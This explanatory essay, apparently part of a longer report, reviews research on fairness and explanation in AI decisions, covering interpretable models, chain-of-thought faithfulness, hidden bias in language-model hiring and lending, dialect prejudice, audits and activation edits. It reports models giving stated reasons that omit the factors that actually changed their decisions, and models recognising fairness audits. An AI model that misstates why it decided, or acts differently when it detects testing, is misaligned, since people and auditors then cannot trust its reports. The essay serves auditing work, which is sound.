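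People made significantly fairer decisions with the recommendations and charts than they did without help, showing less bias by both sex and ethnicity. However, the researchers had balanced the recommendations, which may explain much of the improvement. Adding the charts made decisions only marginally fairer than the recommendations alone did, and did not significantly reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily.

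The study generated the amount of bias in each chart at random, so it can show how people react to a warning but not whether a real warning would help them spot incorrect recommendations. An organisation would also have to measure the bias before warning staff about it, and could then try to correct the model instead of relying on staff to compensate.

### People whom the model judges

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had used AI to help reach a decision against them. Some were told how the AI worked, some were told how it had reached its recommendation, and some were given no explanation. According to *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release of 10 November 2026, both kinds of explanation increased trust and made people less inclined to appeal.

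On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Their intention to appeal averaged 5.26 with no explanation, 4.46 when they learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 when they learned how it had reached its recommendation. Trust increased mainly because people felt the court respected them, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

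Supporters of a right to explanation see this as evidence that reasons can make people feel respected even when they lose. It may also help if fewer people spend money on hopeless appeals. But the press release reports no comparison of correct and incorrect decisions, so the result does not show that explanations helped people decide when to appeal.

Explanations can leave more wrong decisions in place if they discourage people from appealing. Suppose a court makes 1,000 decisions against people, and 100 of them are wrong. Without explanations, 60% of people appeal, so 60 of the wrong decisions go to a higher court. If explanations reduce the appeal rate to 45% for everyone, only 45 do. The higher court will hear 150 fewer appeals and may conclude that people are more satisfied, but 15 more people will be left with a wrong decision.

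Explanations don't always increase trust. Deck and colleagues cite research in which people thought a system was less fair once explanations helped them understand that its results were biased. They distinguish the claim that explanations help people judge fairness from the claim that explanations make a system seem fairer, and the Dublin study supports only the latter claim. A better test involving people the system judges would give some of them a correct decision and others a decision containing an error, then check whether explanations increased appeals mainly among those who received an error.

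### Interpretable models compared with post hoc explanations

None of these experiments gave people an accurate interpretable model and an explained black box with the same hidden bias, so they can't show which makes the bias easier to notice. Bell and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison, but they measured understanding rather than whether people noticed bias. Their participants understood the interpretable models no better than the black boxes, whether or not those had SHAP explanations. SHAP was most useful when the inputs that mattered in one case differed from those that mattered overall.

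Interpretable models also vary in how easy they are to use. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of models that researchers usually consider interpretable, and to predict how an output would change if an input changed. Their accuracy fell as the calculation required more operations. A short rule might have helped in the bar exam study, because people could read "fail Black men and pass everyone else" without a chart. An EBM with dozens of curves would give staff far more to examine, and they could overlook a bad curve just as people overlooked the weight on bathrooms.

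Interpretable models have a clearer advantage for developers, who can check and correct the model's actual calculation, as in the asthma case. But that case isn't a controlled comparison, and a developer with enough time and data can also find faults in a black box by testing it.

For staff who use a model every day, how an organisation presents it may matter as much as the choice of model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own estimate before showing them the prediction, warning them about unusual cases, and showing the model's weights only on request. Their experiments, in which people estimated apartment prices, support the first two suggestions. The experiments did not test the third, or whether any of the three would help staff notice bias against a group.

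## Language models that decide and give their own reasons

An employer can ask a large language model to read a CV and decide whether to interview the applicant. A large language model is a neural network, usually with billions of weights, that developers train to predict text and then to follow instructions. It is far too complex for anyone to follow, and the companies behind the leading commercial models keep the weights secret. Rudin's remedy is mostly unavailable here, because no interpretable model can read a CV or a letter of complaint nearly as well as a language model can. An employer could have a language model turn each CV into a table and score the table with an interpretable model, but nobody could follow how the language model filled in the table.

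Unlike a boosted ensemble, a language model can write out reasons in ordinary words, without a separate tool such as SHAP. Users can ask for step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before the answer, and developers train "reasoning models" to produce it routinely. A rejected applicant would find this text much easier to read than a SHAP chart, but it explains her rejection only if the reasons in it are the ones that affected the decision.

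### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A model's stated reasoning is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. According to *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), it can be unfaithful by giving reasons that played no part in the answer or by leaving out factors that influenced it.

Researchers test for omissions by adding a cue that should make no difference, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the cue. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues added text that suggested a particular answer. This significantly changed the models' answers, but the reasoning did not mention it, as *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts. For example, a user might write that the answer is probably B, and the model might then choose B and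 give a plausible argument for it. A reader who saw only the argument would not know that the user's remark had changed the answer. Later researchers found the same problem in reasoning models, which sometimes denied that the question contained a hint even though the hint had influenced their answers.

*Position* (2026) proposes a different test, which changes the factors presented as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether its answer changes as that reasoning implies. If a model refuses a loan and gives the applicant's high debts as the reason, lowering the debts in her file should make approval more likely.

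*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced its answer. That is reasonable if the stated steps also influenced the answer, since any short account leaves something out. But the omission matters to someone looking for discrimination, because an accurate summary of an applicant's experience could leave out that her name had changed the result.

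*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares the reasoning that models gave when they reached opposite answers to the same question. These texts were 96% as similar to each other as texts that led to the same answer, and mostly differed only in their final attribution. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed significantly when its answer did. If almost the same reasoning can precede either answer, it can't fully explain why the model gave one answer rather than the other.

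### Hiring with realistic details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) examined bias in models' hiring decisions and the reasons the models gave. Earlier researchers had given models CVs that differed only in the applicant's name or pronouns, and found that telling the model not to discriminate largely removed any gap between groups. Karvonen and Marks got the same result with four versions of that instruction. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

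The instructions not to discriminate were still in place, but gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points. For Mistral Small, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the praise for diversity in Meta's description of its culture was responsible, but the gaps remained about as large after they removed it.

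The gaps were also hard to predict. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking the models to reason first removed the gaps, but they returned when the researchers also told the models to be highly selective. For that last test, the researchers used an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. An employer that tested only one of these set-ups could easily have been wrong about the others.

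Karvonen and Marks then searched the models' reasoning for references to race or gender, using keywords and a review by GPT-4o. They found none, even where the gaps were statistically significant. They also looked at Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning mode in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 CVs, changing only the signal of race or gender changed the decision, and the reasoning never acknowledged this. Sixty-three cases can't rule out that the reasoning would acknowledge it a few per cent of the time, but a manager who relied on the stated reasons to detect this bias would almost always have missed it.

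Karvonen and Marks suggest that stated reasoning may be more faithful on problems that a model can solve only by working through the steps. By contrast, a model choosing between CVs can give a plausible justification for almost any decision. Their study is a limited guide to real hiring because it used CVs from information technology and mostly left out detailed job descriptions.

### How often the reasoning names the deciding factor

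An auditor who looks only for race and gender may miss other influences. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, therefore built a program that proposes its own suspects:

1. A language model reads 30 applications, without the decisions, and lists features that might affect the outcome.
2. For each feature, it writes two versions of many applications, one that emphasises the feature and one that removes or reverses it.
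3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasons.
4. The program checks whether the feature changes decisions in one direction significantly more often than in the other, and how often the reasoning cites the feature when the decision changes.

The program reports a hidden bias if the effect is significant and the reasoning cites the feature in at most 30% of the changed cases. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect, whether or not it is unfair.

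One study tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loan applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than those with a majority religion. When a change of religion changed the decision, the reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In two applications with identical finances, the reasoning treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. The refused applicant could have confirmed that the ratio was correct, but it couldn't explain why only one application was approved, since both had the same ratio.

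Most of the hidden effects were between 2 and 6 points. The gender effects favoured women, and the race and ethnicity effects favoured minorities. Some effects did not directly involve a protected attribute. Two Gemma models approved loan applications more often when they were written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points, and both also favoured applicants with better English. Tone and quality of English could act as proxies for class or national origin, and an audit that only swapped names would not detect their effects.

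Models differed greatly in how often their responses mentioned such features. Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses mentioned one race-related feature 67.5% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Some of Grok's responses noted an applicant's background but described it as irrelevant to the loan. Arcuschin and colleagues count that as citing the feature, but the statement would be false if race did affect the decision. Counting mentions can therefore make reasoning look more faithful than it is.

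Training a model to reason did not seem to reduce hidden bias. On the loan task, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had as many hidden biases as a related model without that training. The method is imperfect. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, the program detected 85% of the biases, and its judgements about whether reasoning cited a feature matched people's 84% of the time. All seven models date from 2025, so newer models may mention the factors that influence their decisions more or less often.

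### Prejudice against dialects

A model can also treat people differently because of how they write. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models tweets in African American English and standard American English, and asked about the people who wrote them. One set paired tweets with the same meaning, such as one that began "I be so happy when I wake up" and another that began "I am so happy". The researchers never mentioned race.

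Researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 most strongly associated them with words such as "intelligent" and "ambitious". For people who wrote in African American English, the strongest associations included "suspicious" and "aggressive". The models also matched these writers with less prestigious jobs.

The 2024 preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* describes hypothetical trials in which language models were given only a short text by the defendant as evidence. The models chose conviction 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time when the text was in African American English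 and 22.8% when it was in standard English.

Larger models expressed less open prejudice against African Americans but had more covert prejudice against African American English. GPT-3.5, which was trained on human feedback, described African Americans much more favourably than GPT-3 did, but its associations with the dialect were not significantly better. A developer who tested models only by asking about race would have seen steady improvement and missed the covert prejudice.

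Researchers have since found dialect bias in newer models. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) gave three models 15 pairs of sentences. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to choose between software engineer and janitor, it chose janitor for 14 of the 15 writers of African American English and 8 of the 15 writers of standard English. The other two models showed little or no difference on this question. Fifteen pairs are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but they show that it had not disappeared.

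Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, tested ten models on seven German dialects. The models had to assign two writers to opposite options, such as a job stall for psychiatrists and one for farmworkers. GPT-5 Mini gave dialect writers the less educated role in about 95% of its choices, a score of 0.91 on a scale where 0 is unbiased and 1 means every choice followed the stereotype. Larger models were again worse. In decisions about dialect texts, the larger of two models from the same family was more biased in all 22 comparisons with a significant difference.

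The choice between two writers may have made the bias look larger than separate decisions would have. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models from 2024 rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. Ratings of the dialects generally differed more when the model was given both versions of a tweet together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was 52% larger. An employer that ranks applicants side by side could therefore get more biased results than one that scores each separately.

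Both studies also complicate Hofmann and colleagues' finding that prejudice is mostly covert. Naming the dialect often increased the bias, including in 88% of the significant comparisons for the German decisions. Bui and colleagues point out that developers have focused on problems such as racism and sexism and largely overlooked dialect, which may be why models still openly disfavour people described in a prompt as dialect speakers.

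### Audits of hiring and lending in 2026

Recent name-based audits have found much less bias against minorities. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of job applications that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. The 13 later models either had no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. The change over time is uncertain because only one model was from 2023. The researchers also allowed only yes-or-no answers, without reasoning.

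Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons between groups. Their hiring tests were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as one reported in earlier research, but their lending and triage tests were not.

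Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models often recognise an audit. When four candidates had identical qualifications and differed only in name, the models ranked them equally every time. Asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They also ranked candidates equally when only a detail such as a hobby differed, so equal rankings may reflect the otherwise identical content rather than an attempt to look fair. The researchers therefore relied on rankings in which qualifications also varied, which the models seldom identified as tests unless a multiple-choice question suggested it.

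These results don't contradict the larger gaps that Karvonen and Marks found, because both audits used short prompts without descriptions of a company's culture. Results can also depend on which clues a CV gives about the applicant's background. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), anonymous CVs differed from a neutral version only in a line listing the applicant's languages, and none of the jobs asked for a language. With GPT-5 mini, the average rate at which these CVs beat the neutral version varied by up to 13.3 percentage points between the ethnic groups associated with the languages. With Mistral Small, it varied by less than one point.

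The wording of a job advert can also affect how models score candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that six models gave women lower scores when the advert used "agentic" language, which stresses qualities such as assertiveness. Coded exclusionary language lowered the scores of non-White candidates by much more. The prompts stated the candidates' race or gender, and those labels were the main cause of the differences. Models that favour women or minorities in one setting can therefore disadvantage them in another.

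*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) examined the reasons four small open models gave for refusing mortgages. It used real US applications, comparing versions from mostly White neighbourhoods with versions from minority neighbourhoods. Across almost 268,000 evaluations, the models' reasons for refusal differed between the two versions. Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably reduce the differences, and across models they widened the gap in the use of "Other", the vaguest reason. The models' reasons also matched those of real lenders poorly, and often slightly worse for minority neighbourhoods.

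Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 applicants in each of two neighbourhoods. It cites high debt for most of those it refuses in the first and "Other" for most in the second. An audit of approval rates would find no difference, but refused applicants in the second neighbourhood would have much less chance of contesting the decision or qualifying next time. A US lender that copied the model's reasons into its legally required notices might also be giving applicants false reasons. Mortgage applications already contain tabular data, so a lender could avoid the problem by using an interpretable model.

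### What a model's internals can explain

Some researchers look inside the model rather than rely on what it writes. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks used these to find a "direction" for race. They averaged the activations separately for texts about White people and texts about Black people, then took the difference between the two averages, after adjusting for scale. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

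They then changed the activations at every layer while the model read a CV:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the list of activations, u is the direction for race (scaled to length one), and v·u measures how far v lies along that direction. The midpoint between the two groups' average values of v·u is b. If the averages are 5 and 1, b is 3. A CV at 4.6 moves down by 1.6 and one at 1.2 moves up by 1.8, so both end at 3. The model then can't use that direction to tell the CVs apart, although it may still represent race in other ways.

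The edit usually reduced the gaps to under one percentage point, and always to under 2.5, in the four open models. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college. This suggests the models had inferred race from the college, which they could still do if an employer removed applicants' names. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

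The same approach has had some success with dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) traces a model's preference for continuing a text in standard English to particular layers. Changing the activations in those layers shifted the preference more than prompting or further training did. The preference concerns the model's choice of words, not its judgements of people.

An employer could investigate a rejection by running the applicant's CV through the model with and without such an edit. If the decision changed, race might have affected the original result. But the direction comes from average differences between two sets of texts, so it may also include differences other than race. The edit can also change decisions for reasons unrelated to race, and for some models it slightly changed the overall acceptance rate even where there had been little bias.

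Bias is especially hard to identify from a single borderline decision. In Gao and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5-turbo, changing the name changed the decision in 1,396 pairs. The model favored the applicant with the White name in 953 of them and the applicant with the Black name in 443. This imbalance is good evidence of bias across the whole group, but because decisions changed in both directions, a single changed decision shows only that the model was sensitive to that name. It doesn't show that the model would generally treat the applicant worse because of her race.

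Even if removing the race direction clearly made no difference, the applicant still wouldn't know whether the model had rejected her for her experience, her writing style or something nobody had tested. Current methods can't turn the activations into a complete and reliable list of reasons for one decision. Most employers couldn't make this edit to a leading commercial model, because they can send it text but can't access its activations. They can still test a stated reason by changing one fact in the applicant's CV at a time and running the model again.
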